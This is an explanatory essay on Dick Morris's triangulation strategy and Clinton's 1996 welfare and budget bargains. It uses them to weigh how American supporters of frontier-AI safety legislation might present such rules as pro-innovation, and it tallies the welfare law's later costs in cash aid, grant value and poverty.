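# AI Safety Rules as Pro-Innovation Policy: Clinton's Triangulation and the Cost of the 1996 Bargains

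## What is triangulation, and what would it mean for an AI safety law?

Triangulation is a political strategy in which a politician takes over an issue associated with the other party, to neutralise it and to stand apart from both parties. The American consultant Dick Morris named the strategy while advising President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, before the 1996 election. Tony Blair in Britain and Emmanuel Macron in France later used versions of it. American supporters of safety rules for artificial intelligence need votes from both parties, and could seek them by presenting the rules as good for innovation, or even as a form of deregulation. Clinton made bargains of this kind with a Republican Congress, and the resulting laws are now thirty years old, which is long enough to assess their drawbacks.

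### Clinton and Morris after 1994

In November 1994 the Republicans gained 52 seats in the House and eight in the Senate without losing a single incumbent, and took control of both chambers for the first time in forty years. Pfiffner (2000), in *President Clinton, Newt Gingrich, and the 104th Congress*, traces much of the Democrats' weakness to Clinton's failed health care plan. Republicans could attack the plan as big government and cite its failure as proof that Democrats could not govern. They had campaigned on the Contract with America, a ten-point programme that included a balanced budget and welfare reform, and the House passed almost all of it within a hundred days. By April 1995 Clinton was publicly insisting that the president was still "relevant".

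Morris had worked for Clinton in Arkansas, but by 1994 all his clients were Republicans. Clinton brought him back in secret after the election, under the code name "Charlie". In Frontline's *dick morris*, a June 2000 interview for American public television, Morris said he thought Clinton had gone wrong by agreeing to govern through the Democratic caucus alone. This meant Clinton had to satisfy every faction in the caucus, and he still lacked the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. Morris wanted him to move to the centre and pass bills with Republican votes.

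The balanced budget was the first big test. In February 1995 Clinton sent Congress a budget with no further deficit reduction, which, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995), left the painful cuts, and the blame for them, to the Republicans. In June he reversed course and gave a speech announcing his own plan to balance the budget. By Morris's account, every member of the White House staff except Erskine Bowles opposed the speech. Democratic leaders in Congress got no warning. "You didn't even blow a kiss," Representative Charles Rangel complained to the president that autumn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats Fear How Far Clinton Will Bend on GOP Budget* (1995).

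### What the word means

Morris defined triangulation in at least two ways that do not quite agree. In 2000 he told Frontline that a president should "take the best from each party's agenda" and find a solution somewhere above both. On welfare, this meant taking day care and food supplements from the left, and work requirements and time limits from the right. In his 2003 book *Power Plays*, he told politicians to apply their own party's solutions to the other side's problems: "Use your tools to fix their car." The purpose, according to a passage quoted in Political Dictionary's *Triangulation*, is to solve the problems that motivate the other party's voters "so as to defang ...".

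Critics use the word differently. *What is Triangulation?*, Bank's explainer for FactCheck.org, describes it as Democrats advocating some Republican positions, or the reverse. The journalist Brian Beutler defined it as the appropriation of another party's policy ideas. *“Triangulation” in Context*, a Democratic Strategist blog post defending the Clintons, replies to Beutler that Morris never argued for this. That is true of the book but harder to defend for the interview, where Morris included time limits, a conservative policy, in his list of things to take.

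Each definition would lead a politician to act differently. Suppose voters in 1995 want fewer people on welfare. Someone who follows *Power Plays* accepts the complaint and answers it with child care and financial support for low-paid workers. The Democratic Strategist describes the administration's plan before 1994 in much these terms, with strong incentives to work but no hard time limits. Someone who follows the interview combines child care with time limits on welfare. Someone who follows the critics' definition signs the Republican bill. Clinton vetoed two welfare bills and signed a third in 1996, and people still disagree about which definition he followed.

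Other uses of the word concern posture more than policy. An Obama White House official quoted in The New Republic's *How Obama Triangulates* took it to mean winning swing voters "by pushing off the left". A sceptic named Bernstein, in The Dish's *What Is Triangulation?* (2010), called it an empty slogan that Morris coined to claim credit for Clinton's re-election.

Bernstein has a point, because Morris is the main source for the claim that his own strategy worked. The Nation's *Advice for Obama* argues that Clinton's ratings began to rise and stay up only after the government shutdown of 14 November 1995, when he was confronting the Republicans rather than meeting them halfway, though the Los Angeles Times was already reporting a recent rise in mid-October. Pfiffner gives much of the credit to Republican overreach. Morris replies that the June speech made the November stand possible, because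 voters could see that the president also wanted a balanced budget and objected only to the cuts. These accounts could all be true, but none supports the stronger claim that repositioning alone rescued Clinton.

### Words, goals and instruments

A politician can borrow from an opponent to different degrees, and the shallowest is to borrow only the opponent's words. Clinton's 1992 promise to "end welfare as we know it" sounded conservative, but his original proposal, as The Democratic Strategist notes elsewhere, kept a personal entitlement to assistance.

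A politician can also adopt the opponent's goal, as Clinton did with the balanced budget. In January 1996 he said that the two sides had already agreed on more than enough savings and that the real dispute was over the country's common obligations (Clinton White House, 1996). His former press secretary Dee Dee Myers described the tactic more bluntly in TPT's *Clinton attempted to take control of the budget from Congress through "triangulation"* (2012): once you accept the balanced budget, "let's have a fight about what we're going to protect".

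Triangulation borrows most from an opponent when it adopts the opponent's policy instruments. Clinton did this when he signed the 1996 welfare law, which put time limits on assistance and replaced the old entitlement with fixed sums for the states.

Borrowing words is packaging, which means changing how a rule is described without changing what it requires. A substantive concession means changing what a law requires, or accepting a provision the other side wants, to win votes. Borrowing an instrument is always a substantive concession, and borrowing a goal tends to become one. Clinton, for example, could not promise a balanced budget without finding cuts somewhere, and Morris suggested cutting the Post Office, the Department of Labor and "minor programs". Borrowing can also deepen over time. Between 1992 and 1996, Clinton went from borrowing words on welfare to borrowing instruments, and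 The Democratic Strategist, though friendly to him, concedes that he went too far in accommodating Republican policy on both welfare and crime.

Triangulation differs from ordinary compromise, in which two parties that disagree about a number settle on one in between and everyone still knows which side wanted more. Triangulation changes which side stands for what, and it doesn't require an agreement. Clinton adopted the goal of a balanced budget in June 1995, but the two sides didn't reach a deal until 1997. Triangulation also differs from logrolling, in which legislators trade votes on unrelated matters. A senator might back an AI bill in return for help with a farm bill, and nobody would have to change their position or how they describe it.

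### Who owns the issue

Triangulation involves an issue that the other party owns. A party owns an issue when the public has a settled belief that it handles the issue better than the other party does, and pollsters measure this by asking people which party handles the issue better. In *Partisan Priorities*, the political scientist Patrick Egan used thousands of such questions from forty years of American surveys. He distinguishes consensus issues, where nearly everyone wants the same result (safe streets, good schools, lower taxes), from divisive ones such as abortion, where they don't. Parties own only consensus issues. He finds that they earn ownership by making an issue a priority in lawmaking and spending year after year, not by having more popular policies or getting better results.

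Parties seem able to neutralise a rival's advantage on an issue, but they rarely capture the issue itself. Most issues belonged to the same party in the 2010s as in the 1970s. Clinton's tax cuts for families and the working poor barely reduced the Republican lead on taxes, and George W. Bush's expansion of Medicare in 2003 barely reduced the Democratic lead on health care. *Steal me if you can!* reports an online experiment in Belgium in which campaign messages did not enable parties to take over issues that voters spontaneously connected with a rival. On crime, the usual counterexample, Clinton did neutralise the Republican advantage, partly by shifting the argument from punishment to prevention. Emphasising a party's ownership of an issue may also influence few voters. Wright, Clifford and Simas (2022) found that it now matters only to independents, since partisans already think their own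 party more competent.

Neither party had a secure lead on AI in the autumn of 2026, and the leads varied too much between polls to reflect settled beliefs. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll that put the Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%, within the margin of error. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had the Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%, with more people offering no opinion on AI than on any of the six other issues it covered. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), the Democrats led by 32% to 23%, but 44% trusted neither party or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration.

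Strictly speaking, then, nobody can triangulate on AI itself. But Republicans have long been known as the party against regulation, and a sponsor of AI safety rules would be borrowing that reputation.

Voters may not need pro-innovation language to support AI safety rules. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, and most put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Quinnipiac found that 71% prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. If these figures are even roughly right, the people whom pro-innovation language has to win over are mainly legislators and the president.

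### What AI safety rules require

Most of the recent safety bills concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which legislators usually define by computing power and the developer's revenue. Typically the developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. It must follow that framework, report serious incidents to a public authority, and not punish employees who raise concerns. Some proposals add an audit of the developer's safety practices by an independent verification organisation, a licensed private body. Others rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

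People see an AI safety law as regulation because, in the ordinary sense, it is. The government sets duties for private firms and can fine them for a breach, and the firms pay to comply before anyone has been harmed. Opponents would leave safety to the companies or accept at most light-touch regulation, which relies more on broad principles and firms' own controls than on detailed rules and inspection. President Trump took the first position when he argued at a 2026 summit that AI firms should "self-regulate".

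A sponsor who borrows only the other side's language keeps every duty in the bill and calls the bill pro-innovation, perhaps arguing that customers will not buy what they do not trust. The open questions are whether that description is true and whether it changes any legislator's vote.

A sponsor who borrows the goal, as Clinton did with the budget, accepts that the United States should build AI quickly and stay ahead of China, and then argues about what to protect along the way. But every later dispute over the law is then partly about speed, and supporters of a safety test that delays a release have to justify it on those terms.

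Borrowing the instrument means accepting tools that opponents of regulation want, such as preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, or a safe harbour, which gives legal protection to a company that meets stated conditions. What remains of the bill may then no longer reduce the risk. Morris's two recipes again lead to different policies. Companies complain that state AI laws differ from one another. Under the rule in *Power Plays*, the sponsor would address that complaint with a safety advocate's tool, a single national testing standard strict enough to give states less reason to write their own. Under the critics' definition, the sponsor would simply vote to override the states.

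### A ledger for bargains

To compare the bargains of 1996 with those over AI, it is useful to put the same four questions to each:

1. What did the sponsors concede? Only changes in what the law requires count here, so pure packaging scores nothing.
2. What did they gain? This means provisions in force, and not votes in committee or praise from the other side.
3. Who paid? Often it was someone outside the room. In 1995 Representative Jim McDermott feared that Morris had told Clinton to cut congressional Democrats loose "and let them sink in deep water". Morris later said that he had not cared at all whether Democrats controlled Congress.
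4. How long did the gain last? A concession written into statute can outlive the benefit that paid for it.

On the budget, for example, Clinton conceded the goal of balance and some spending cuts, and gained protection for Medicare, Medicaid, education and the environment. Smaller programmes lost funding, and congressional Democrats lost an issue to run on. The budget was in surplus from 1998 to 2001, in good part because of a strong economy, and returned to deficit in 2002.

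The second entry depends on what would have happened without the bargain, which is always a guess. Of the 21 legislative items in the Contract with America, the House passed 20, the Senate passed 13, and eight became law. If a president had refused to deal in 1995, often no law would have passed, which for a Democrat was sometimes the better result. An advocate of AI safety rules is in a different position, because when a safety bill fails, developers keep whatever freedom they already had.

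## What did Clinton give up and get in the 1996 welfare law?

Clinton vetoed Republican welfare plans in December 1995 and January 1996, and the bill he signed in August 1996 was better than either. But neither veto reversed his largest concession, which he had made in September 1995.

Clinton gave up the federal entitlement to Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the cash programme for poor families that Americans usually called "welfare". According to Edelman's *The Worst Thing Bill Clinton Has Done* (1997), the entitlement meant that any family that met the federal definition of need and the law's other conditions got help, and that the federal government paid each state a share of the cost, however many families qualified. States set the benefit amounts, and no state's benefits lifted a family out of poverty, even with food stamps. Edelman resigned as a senior official at the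 Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) over the 1996 law, so he is not a neutral source, but his account of what the old system guaranteed is precise.

### The promise and the 1994 bill

The promise to "end welfare as we know it" began as a way to get a speech into the news. Bruce Reed, who drafted the speech in the autumn of 1991 and later became Clinton's main welfare adviser, tells the story in the Miller Center's *Interview 2 with Bruce Reed* (2014). A colleague showed him a paper by the poverty scholar David Ellwood proposing a pilot programme that limited benefits to between 18 and 36 months. They couldn't make that range sound dramatic, so they settled on two years and left the details for later. Clinton's companion slogan was "Two years and you're off". Edelman thinks the vagueness was deliberate. Voters could hear a hard cut-off, though Clinton never explicitly promised one.

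The bill he sent to Congress in June 1994 was much gentler than the slogan. Parents on welfare would get training and child care for up to two years. After that their cheques would stop, but the state would provide a subsidised job, usually at the minimum wage for 15 to 35 hours a week, according to HHS's *The Work and Responsibility Act of 1994* (1994). They would lose support only if they refused work or broke the rules. States would start with parents born after 1971. *The Administration's Welfare Reform Proposals* (Tapogna, Isaacs and Rosenbaum, 1994), a Congressional Budget Office estimate, projected that the new rules would reach 1.83 million families by 1999, with 670,000 exempt. Another 2.74 million families, headed by older adults, would have stayed under the existing rules.

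Helping people into work costs more at first than sending them cheques, but Clinton's economic team left welfare reform out of the 1993 budget plan because they expected Republicans, who cared about the issue, to help pay for it. Reed calls this a "colossal misinterpretation", because Republicans wanted reform but didn't want to spend money on it. His task force therefore had to find savings, mostly in other programmes for the poor. About two-fifths of the financing came from a rule that would have made it harder for legal immigrants with American sponsors to get aid. Tapogna and colleagues put the saving at $2.9 billion over five years. Republicans later cut immigrants' benefits far more deeply, but Clinton had already proposed paying for part of welfare reform by restricting their aid.

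Democratic leaders in Congress did not want the bill. Speaker Thomas Foley and Majority Leader Richard Gephardt pleaded with Clinton not to send it. Robert Matsui, whose subcommittee would have handled it, called taking up the issue political suicide. Congress adjourned without acting, and Clinton had still not fulfilled his famous promise when the Republicans won the November elections.

### The concession before the vetoes

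Early in 1995 the Republicans took Clinton at his word and proposed to replace AFDC with a block grant, a fixed sum for each state that would not rise automatically with need. They also proposed a lifetime limit of five years on welfare, with no guarantee of a job afterwards. The White House attacked the talk of orphanages and the plan to turn school lunches into a block grant. It also called the first House bill weak on work, which embarrassed the Republicans into toughening it. Edelman complains that Clinton said nothing about the five-year limit or the end of the entitlement.

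The Senate bill was milder but still contained both. According to an analysis that Donna Shalala, the HHS secretary, gave Clinton on 15 September, it would push more than a million children into poverty. He endorsed the bill anyway, while asking for improvements, and the Senate passed it 87 to 12 on 19 September. Edelman believes that nearly all the Democratic senators would have opposed the block grant if Clinton had. Reed explains the endorsement by saying that the White House could ask for changes more credibly if it was for something.

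The tactic may well have helped with the details, but Edelman's account fits the later record better on the guarantee of cash assistance. In his *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval Legislation* (1996), written that January, Clinton objected to the bill's child care provisions, its loss of guaranteed health coverage, and its cuts to food stamps, foster care, school lunches and help for disabled children. He said that he strongly supported time limits and work requirements, and he did not mention the cash guarantee.

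Clinton seems not to have valued that guarantee very highly. By Reed's account, he thought of AFDC as a block grant already, because each state set its own benefit level, about $150 a month in Texas and $700 in Alaska. He saw Medicaid, the health programme for the poor, differently because federal law defined what it had to cover. That is a fair point about benefit levels, but AFDC also guaranteed that a state could not turn away a family that qualified, or run out of federal money in a recession. Edelman adds that Medicaid had more political protection. It paid the nursing-home bills of many middle-income people's parents, and hospitals and nursing homes would have fought a block grant, while welfare recipients had no comparable allies.

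### What the vetoes won

The Republicans folded their welfare bill into the budget that Clinton vetoed on 6 December 1995. His chief of staff, Leon Panetta, then said on television that Clinton would have vetoed the welfare part on its own, so the Republicans sent it to him as a separate bill. The House passed it on 21 December by 245 to 178, according to ProPublica, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Clinton vetoed it on 9 January. The next day Bob Dole, the Senate majority leader and a presidential candidate, told the Senate that Clinton bore "total responsibility" for the survival of a failed system (Congressional Record, 1996).

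The table below compares the three stages. It follows the Congressional Research Service's *New Welfare Law* and Edelman's figures for the signed law. It relies largely on Clinton's own objections for the vetoed bills, so it probably emphasizes the bills' worst features.

| | Clinton's 1994 bill | Vetoed bills, 1995–96 | Signed law, August 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash assistance | Entitlement stays | Block grant | Block grant |
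| Time limit | Two years, then a subsidised job | Five years in a lifetime | Five years in a lifetime; states may exempt 20% of cases |
| Work requirements | Training first, then compulsory work | Present, but too weak for Clinton | Work after two years; half of each state's families in work or off the rolls by 2002 |
| Child care | Guaranteed during training and work, and for a year after leaving welfare | Too little, according to Clinton | $14 billion over six years, $4 billion above existing law |
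| Medicaid | Guarantee stays | No guarantee for families on welfare; the December budget also had a Medicaid block grant | Guarantee stays |
| Food stamps | National programme stays | Spending cap, optional block grant and cuts | National programme stays, with about $24 billion of cuts besides those for immigrants |
| Legal immigrants | Stricter rules for those with sponsors | Deep cuts | Most lose food stamps and Supplemental Security Income, the cash aid for elderly and disabled people |
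| Federal budget | Costs $4.8 billion over five years | Saves about $60 billion | Saves about $57 billion |

The gains in the right-hand column are substantial. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Secretary of Health and Human Services Donna Shalala* (1996), Shalala listed about ten, including the protection of Medicaid and food stamps, the removal of a block grant for foster care and adoption services, and a $2 billion fund for states in a recession, double the earlier amount. Not all of them came from the vetoes. Reed admitted at the same briefing that a ban on aid to unmarried teenage mothers had been dropped from the bill before the first veto. It is also hard to tell how much of the $4 billion for child care came from the vetoes, because Shalala counted it as a gain from the bargaining, while Clinton later measured it against existing law.

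Some of the most valuable changes came very late. California Healthline's *Welfare* reported that in mid-July 1996 the Senate voted down Democratic amendments to keep Medicaid coverage for people on welfare and to remove the option of a food stamp block grant. Both changes were in the final text less than two weeks later. Republicans were then negotiating under a credible threat of a third veto, since Clinton had already used two.

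The vetoes had the least effect on the total savings. Reed told reporters that the savings had fallen from $109 billion to $57 billion, which the White House presented as evidence of how far it had moved the Republicans. But the $109 billion came from the original House package of early 1995, and the bill Clinton vetoed in January saved about $60 billion by his own count. The $60 billion and $57 billion totals may not cover exactly the same years, but the vetoes clearly changed which programmes lost money much more than how much was lost. Shalala told a reporter that the administration's own starting point in 1994 had been "deficit-neutral, basically".

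Many of the remaining cuts fell on legal immigrants. By Edelman's figures, excluding them from benefits would save about $22 billion over six years, roughly 40% of the total savings. Almost 800,000 of them received Supplemental Security Income, and he expected most to lose it. New arrivals could not get most federal aid for the poor during their first five years in the country. The law also limited unemployed adults under 50 without children to three months of food stamps in any three years.

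### The argument over signing

House and Senate negotiators finished the bill late on 30 July, and Clinton and his advisers argued over it in the Cabinet Room for about two and a half hours the next morning. The White House press office confirmed that Dick Morris was not there. Morris had been telling everyone that his polls required Clinton to sign. Edelman says the polls showed that very few people would change their vote whether or not he signed, and Clinton, who expected to beat Dole regardless, asked his advisers to leave politics aside.

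Most of the Cabinet members present wanted a veto. Shalala argued against the bill, and so did Panetta, the son of immigrants, who as a congressman had written some of the food stamp provisions it repealed. Some objected only to the cuts, and others to the welfare provisions as well. The commerce secretary, Mickey Kantor, and a few of the White House staff wanted Clinton to sign. Reed made the main argument for signing. He said that the welfare provisions were better than the administration could have hoped for, that the new powers to collect child support were worth having by themselves, and that Clinton had made a promise and might never get another chance to keep it. He added that the immigrant cuts were so harsh that Congress would have to come back and fix them.

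Clinton agreed that this was a good welfare bill wrapped in a "sack of shit". According to Reed, he was content with the welfare provisions but agonised over whether they were worth the harm to immigrants. The argument continued with a smaller group in the Oval Office, where Vice President Al Gore reluctantly supported signing. Clinton then announced that he would sign. In his *Remarks on Welfare Reform Legislation and an Exchange With Reporters* (1996), he called the immigrant provision a budget-saving measure that had nothing to do with welfare reform. He also argued that the repairs would be affordable because the bill saved $57 billion, compared with $42 billion under his own plan.

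Shalala publicly defended the decision that afternoon, calling the legislation "a good welfare bill" and declining to reveal what she had advised. This is ordinary Cabinet discipline, but it makes the administration's public statements a poor guide to what its members thought.

The House passed the bill a few hours after the announcement by 328 to 101, with Republicans voting 230 to 2 in favour and Democrats splitting 98 to 98 (ProPublica's *House Vote 383*). The Senate passed it the next day by 78 to 21, with every Republican in favour and Democrats voting 25 to 21 for it (Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00262*). Clinton's position influenced how House Democrats voted. According to Reed, they had not wanted to vote until they knew it, and in early 1995, when he opposed the House bill, only a few of them had voted with the Republicans.

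Clinton signed the law on 22 August. Three officials resigned in protest (Reed 1997, *A Good Start for Welfare Reform*). Two of them, Edelman and Mary Jo Bane, agreed that welfare needed to change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Welfare Fix Needs Some Fixing*. The third was Wendell Primus, who had commissioned the poverty analysis that Shalala gave Clinton in 1995. Edelman limited his public statement to two sentences until after the election because he wanted Clinton to win. He thinks many other critics kept quiet for the same reason, and that a Republican president who signed the same law would have faced much louder opposition.

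### Whose tools?

Part of the law follows Morris's rule in *Power Plays* about using your own party's tools. The child support measures came from Clinton's 1994 bill, and Shalala said the Republicans' first bill had left them out. The law lets states withhold wages from parents who don't pay, take away their driving licences and trace them across state lines. Democrats also wanted the law's child care money and its requirement that states keep up their own welfare spending. Separately, Clinton had expanded a tax credit for low-paid workers in 1993, and he signed a minimum wage increase two days before the welfare bill.

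The block grant and the food stamp cuts were Republican policy tools. The exclusion of legal immigrants is harder to classify. It did nothing to move anyone from welfare to work, so it was closer to a concession than a policy tool.

Clinton got a time limit, which he had campaigned on and proposed in 1994, but gave up the job that was meant to follow it. The Democratic Strategist's *Defining “Triangulation”* suggests that the real argument over the law is whether accepting a time limit betrayed progressive values. But while the phrase "time limit" stayed the same from 1991 to 1996, the requirement behind it changed almost completely. Under Clinton's bill, the state had to find work for people who reached the limit. Under the law, their federal cash stopped, although states could exempt some families and continue helping others with their own money.

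On the whole, the 1996 law does not fit the definition of triangulation in *Power Plays*, though the 1994 bill does. The law is closer to the mixture of both parties' ideas that Morris described to Frontline. But the Republicans supplied its basic structure, and most of what Clinton won softened that structure or kept it from being extended to other programmes.

### Why the Republicans made a deal

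Clinton's veto was necessary, but it produced nothing for months. Dole wanted to campaign on welfare, so he had little reason to want a law signed by Clinton. In February 1996 the nation's governors unanimously adopted plans for welfare and Medicaid. Republicans in Congress combined the two in one bill, knowing Clinton would never accept a block grant for Medicaid. The Feminist Majority Foundation's *Governors and White House Clash on Welfare, Medicaid* reported that Shalala urged the Senate Finance Committee to keep the two separate.

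Reed's small group inside the administration meanwhile followed what they called the "madman theory". They complained loudly about the bills but never stated a bottom line, since the Republicans would have used it to design a bill Clinton had to veto. Edelman, however, remembers Reed and his colleague Rahm Emanuel telling Republicans almost daily that Clinton would sign a welfare bill if they took Medicaid out of it. Both accounts could be true if the group stated one condition and stayed vague about the rest.

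Welfare reform was popular enough that Clinton could act without Congress. He had approved 69 state welfare experiments in 41 states, and in the summer of 1996 he imposed work requirements by executive order. One Republican aide told the White House that his side was "putting up the white flag", because if Clinton was going to reform welfare anyway, they might as well take part. But the issue's popularity would also have made a third veto hard to explain, since Clinton had promised for four years to end welfare. Edelman has little sympathy for this, and says Clinton had put himself in that position.

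The deadlock broke in June 1996, when about 75 House Republicans wrote to Speaker Newt Gingrich asking him to drop the Medicaid provisions and send Clinton a welfare bill. They faced voters in November and feared having no major law to show for their two years in power. Edelman thinks they had also given up on Dole. Dole's campaign was still pleading for a bill that Clinton could not accept, so the Republicans were divided, and those who wanted Clinton's signature had to make concessions to get it.

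The administration gave up the provisions it could most easily do without. At the briefing on 31 July, a reporter asked Shalala whether it was a coincidence that the people harmed by the bill did not have the vote. She replied that the administration had "fought like tigers" for Medicaid, food stamps and child welfare, which serve poor people too. This was true, but the question best fitted legal immigrants, and the White House had won very little for them.

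Clinton's bargaining power ended when he signed the law. A writer in the Texas Observer (1996) asked what leverage he would have to fix the flaws he admitted it had. When reporters at the signing ceremony asked what guarantee there was that anyone would fix the law if Republicans kept control of Congress, he answered, "That's what we have elections for" (*Remarks on Signing the Personal Responsibility and Work Opportunity Reconciliation Act*, 1996).

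## What did the welfare bargain cost, and did it pay politically?

Clinton won re-election in 1996. But the Democrats did not win back Congress, and the public did not become more generous towards the poor, though some of his advisers had predicted it would. Poor families bore most of the cost, because cash help reached far fewer of them after 1996. People still disagree about how badly this hurt them and how much the law raised employment among single mothers.

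### Who still gets cash help

The law replaced AFDC with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a block grant that states use for cash aid and many other purposes. The rolls peaked at 5.1 million families in March 1994 and had fallen below 924,000 by December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PRWORA at 30* (2026).

Falling welfare rolls would be good news if fewer families needed help. *TANF Is a Vital Resource for People Facing Hardship*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), checks this by counting the families who receive cash aid for every 100 families with children in poverty. CBPP campaigns for larger anti-poverty programmes, but its poverty counts come from official survey data and its caseload figures from federal and state records.

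| Year | Families with children in poverty (millions) | Families receiving cash aid (millions) | Aided per 100 in poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 4.22 | 3.47 | 82 |
| 1983 | 6.12 | 3.63 | 59 |
| 1987 | 5.72 | 3.72 | 65 |
| 1991 | 6.48 | 4.43 | 68 |
| 1996 | 6.40 | 4.38 | 68 |
| 2001 | 5.31 | 2.16 | 41 |
| 2006 | 6.04 | 1.90 | 31 |
| 2010 | 7.26 | 1.98 | 27 |
| 2023 | 4.69 | 0.96 | 21 |

The last column only approximates the share of poor families who receive aid, because some families on the rolls have incomes above the poverty line over the whole year, but it is a good guide to the trend. Between 1996 and 2023 the number of poor families fell by 27% and the number receiving aid by 78%. If the rolls had shrunk only as fast as poverty, about 3.2 million families would have received aid in 2023. Lower poverty therefore accounts for roughly a third of the decline, and the rest is because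 the programme reached a smaller share of poor families. That share varies by state, from 65 families per 100 in California to two in Arkansas and Texas.

The table also allows a rough test of Edelman's point that AFDC would grow when need grew. Between 1987 and 1991, the number of poor families rose by about 760,000 and the AFDC rolls by about 715,000. Between 2006 and 2010, a period that included a much deeper recession, the number of poor families rose by 1.2 million and the TANF rolls by only 82,000. But the AFDC rolls did not always grow with need. Between 1979 and 1983, the number of poor families rose by 1.9 million and the rolls by only 163,000. Congress had tightened eligibility in 1981, so the entitlement's protection in a recession depended on Congress keeping the rules in place.

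States had good reasons to let the welfare rolls shrink. A state can meet the federal work standard partly by cutting its caseload, whether or not the families who leave find jobs, and it can spend the money it saves on other services. Cash and similar assistance fell from 71% of spending in 1995 to 24% in 2024. CLASP (2026), an anti-poverty organisation, calculates that spending on cash aid fell from nearly $28 billion in 1997 to $8.4 billion in 2024, measured in 2025 dollars. Much of the difference went to child care, pre-kindergarten classes, child welfare services and state tax credits, which also help poor families. But the rules are loose enough that federal officials found some states funding college scholarships for middle- and high-income people without children. At the end of 2024, states also held almost $8 billion in unspent grants.

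### How the grant lost half its value

The main grant is about $16.5 billion a year, and Congress has never raised it to match inflation or population growth. Its real value in any later year is the dollar amount divided by the rise in prices since the start. The US consumer price index averaged 160.5 in 1997 and 313.7 in 2024, so the calculation runs as follows:

- Rise in prices: 313.7 ÷ 160.5 = 1.954
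- Value of the 2024 grant in 1997 dollars: $16.5 billion ÷ 1.954 = $8.4 billion
- Loss: ($16.5 billion − $8.4 billion) ÷ $16.5 billion = 49%

The Congressional Research Service's *The Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant* gives the same 49%. The grant would have needed to be about $32 billion in 2024 to buy what it bought in 1997.

Inflation cut the value of the fixed TANF grant without anyone having to vote for it. Prices rose by an average of about 2.5% a year, which takes 22% off the value of a fixed sum in ten years and half of it in 28. The actual loss was uneven. It had reached 40% by 2021, and three years of high inflation took another nine points. Nearly all of the 15 block grants in CBPP's *History Shows That Block-Granting Low-Income Programs Leads to Large Funding Declines* have lost value over time, so TANF's decline was not unusual. Anyone who agreed to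 a fixed grant in 1996 could have roughly predicted it.

The 49% fall in the grant's value overstates the loss per poor family, because there are fewer poor families now. The original grant came to about $2,580 for each of the 6.4 million poor families in 1996. The 2023 grant came to about $1,850 in the same dollars for each of 4.7 million poor families, a fall of 28%. Because the rolls shrank, the grant per family actually receiving aid more than doubled. Spending on cash aid fell by about 70%, much more than the value of the grant, so inflation cannot be the whole reason for the fall. Most of it came from decisions by the states.

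### Did the law put mothers to work?

Supporters of the law judged it by whether mothers worked, not by how many families were on the rolls. Ron Haskins, who helped write it, said in 2006 that its most basic idea was that mothers on welfare should be "encouraged, cajoled, and, when necessary, forced to work" (The Society Pages, 2016). Single mothers' employment rate rose by more than ten percentage points between the early 1990s and 2000, and it remains near a record high.

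But the law took effect during an economic boom and soon after Clinton's 1993 expansion of the Earned Income Tax Credit for low-paid workers. Any of the three could have drawn mothers into work, and employment was already rising before he signed the law.

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in the 1990s that randomly assigned families to either a work requirement or the old rules. Both groups lived through the same boom and could claim the same tax credit, so any difference between them came from the requirement. Trisi (2026) summarises 11 of these programmes in *Thirty Years of Evidence Show TANF Policies Reduced Access to Cash Assistance*, a CBPP paper. Eight raised employment in the first two years. By the fifth year, in five of those eight, parents who had faced no requirement were at least as likely to be working, because many of them had found jobs too.

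On average, the 11 programmes cut poverty by 2.1 percentage points but raised deep poverty (income below half the poverty line) by 2.9 points. Some parents seem to have worked more and moved above the line, while others lost their benefits without finding steady work. These experiments are good evidence about work requirements but weaker evidence about the law as a whole, since they came before it and did not test a block grant. They also could not measure the effect on families who might have applied for welfare later but never did.

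To explain the national trend, economists have to compare groups that the policies affected differently. In a 2001 paper, Bruce Meyer and Dan Rosenbaum compared single mothers with single women without children from 1984 to 1996. They attributed a large share of the rise in employment to the tax credit and other tax changes, and smaller shares to benefit cuts and state welfare experiments. Their data end in 1996, the year of the law, so they could not measure its effect. Henrik Kleven has since argued that the tax credit mattered less, because other expansions of it had little effect on whether mothers worked. He thinks the jump after 1993 owed more to welfare reform and the economic boom. Comparing the two groups can isolate a policy's effect only if nothing else changed for single mothers alone, and in the mid-1990s a great deal did. The evidence supports the view that the law helped raise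 employment, but it doesn't settle by how much.

### Did extreme poverty rise?

Kathryn Edin and Luke Shaefer made the strongest claim about harm in their 2015 book *$2.00 a Day*. Using a large government survey, they estimated that in 2011 about 1.5 million households, with roughly three million children, were living on cash incomes of no more than two dollars per person per day. This was more than double the number in 1996. They also spent time with such families, some of whom sold blood plasma for cash.

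Meyer, Wu and colleagues (2019) replied in *The Use and Misuse of Income Data and Extreme Poverty* that most of these households were not so poor. People often forget or leave out income in surveys, so the researchers linked survey answers to tax records and to records of food stamps, housing aid and disability benefits. After they corrected the cash figures, added in-kind benefits and took account of substantial assets, more than 90% of the households counted as extremely poor no longer were. Of the rest, 90% were people living alone. The researchers conclude that welfare reform cannot have raised extreme poverty by much, because so little of it exists.

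This is a strong objection to the headline number. Linked records are much better than memory for measuring how many families have almost no resources, though they miss informal earnings and reveal little about how a family gets through a month without cash. But Edin and Shaefer were mainly counting cash, which is what the law took away. A family with food stamps and no money can eat but can't pay the rent. Fieldwork can show what that life is like, but not how common it is.

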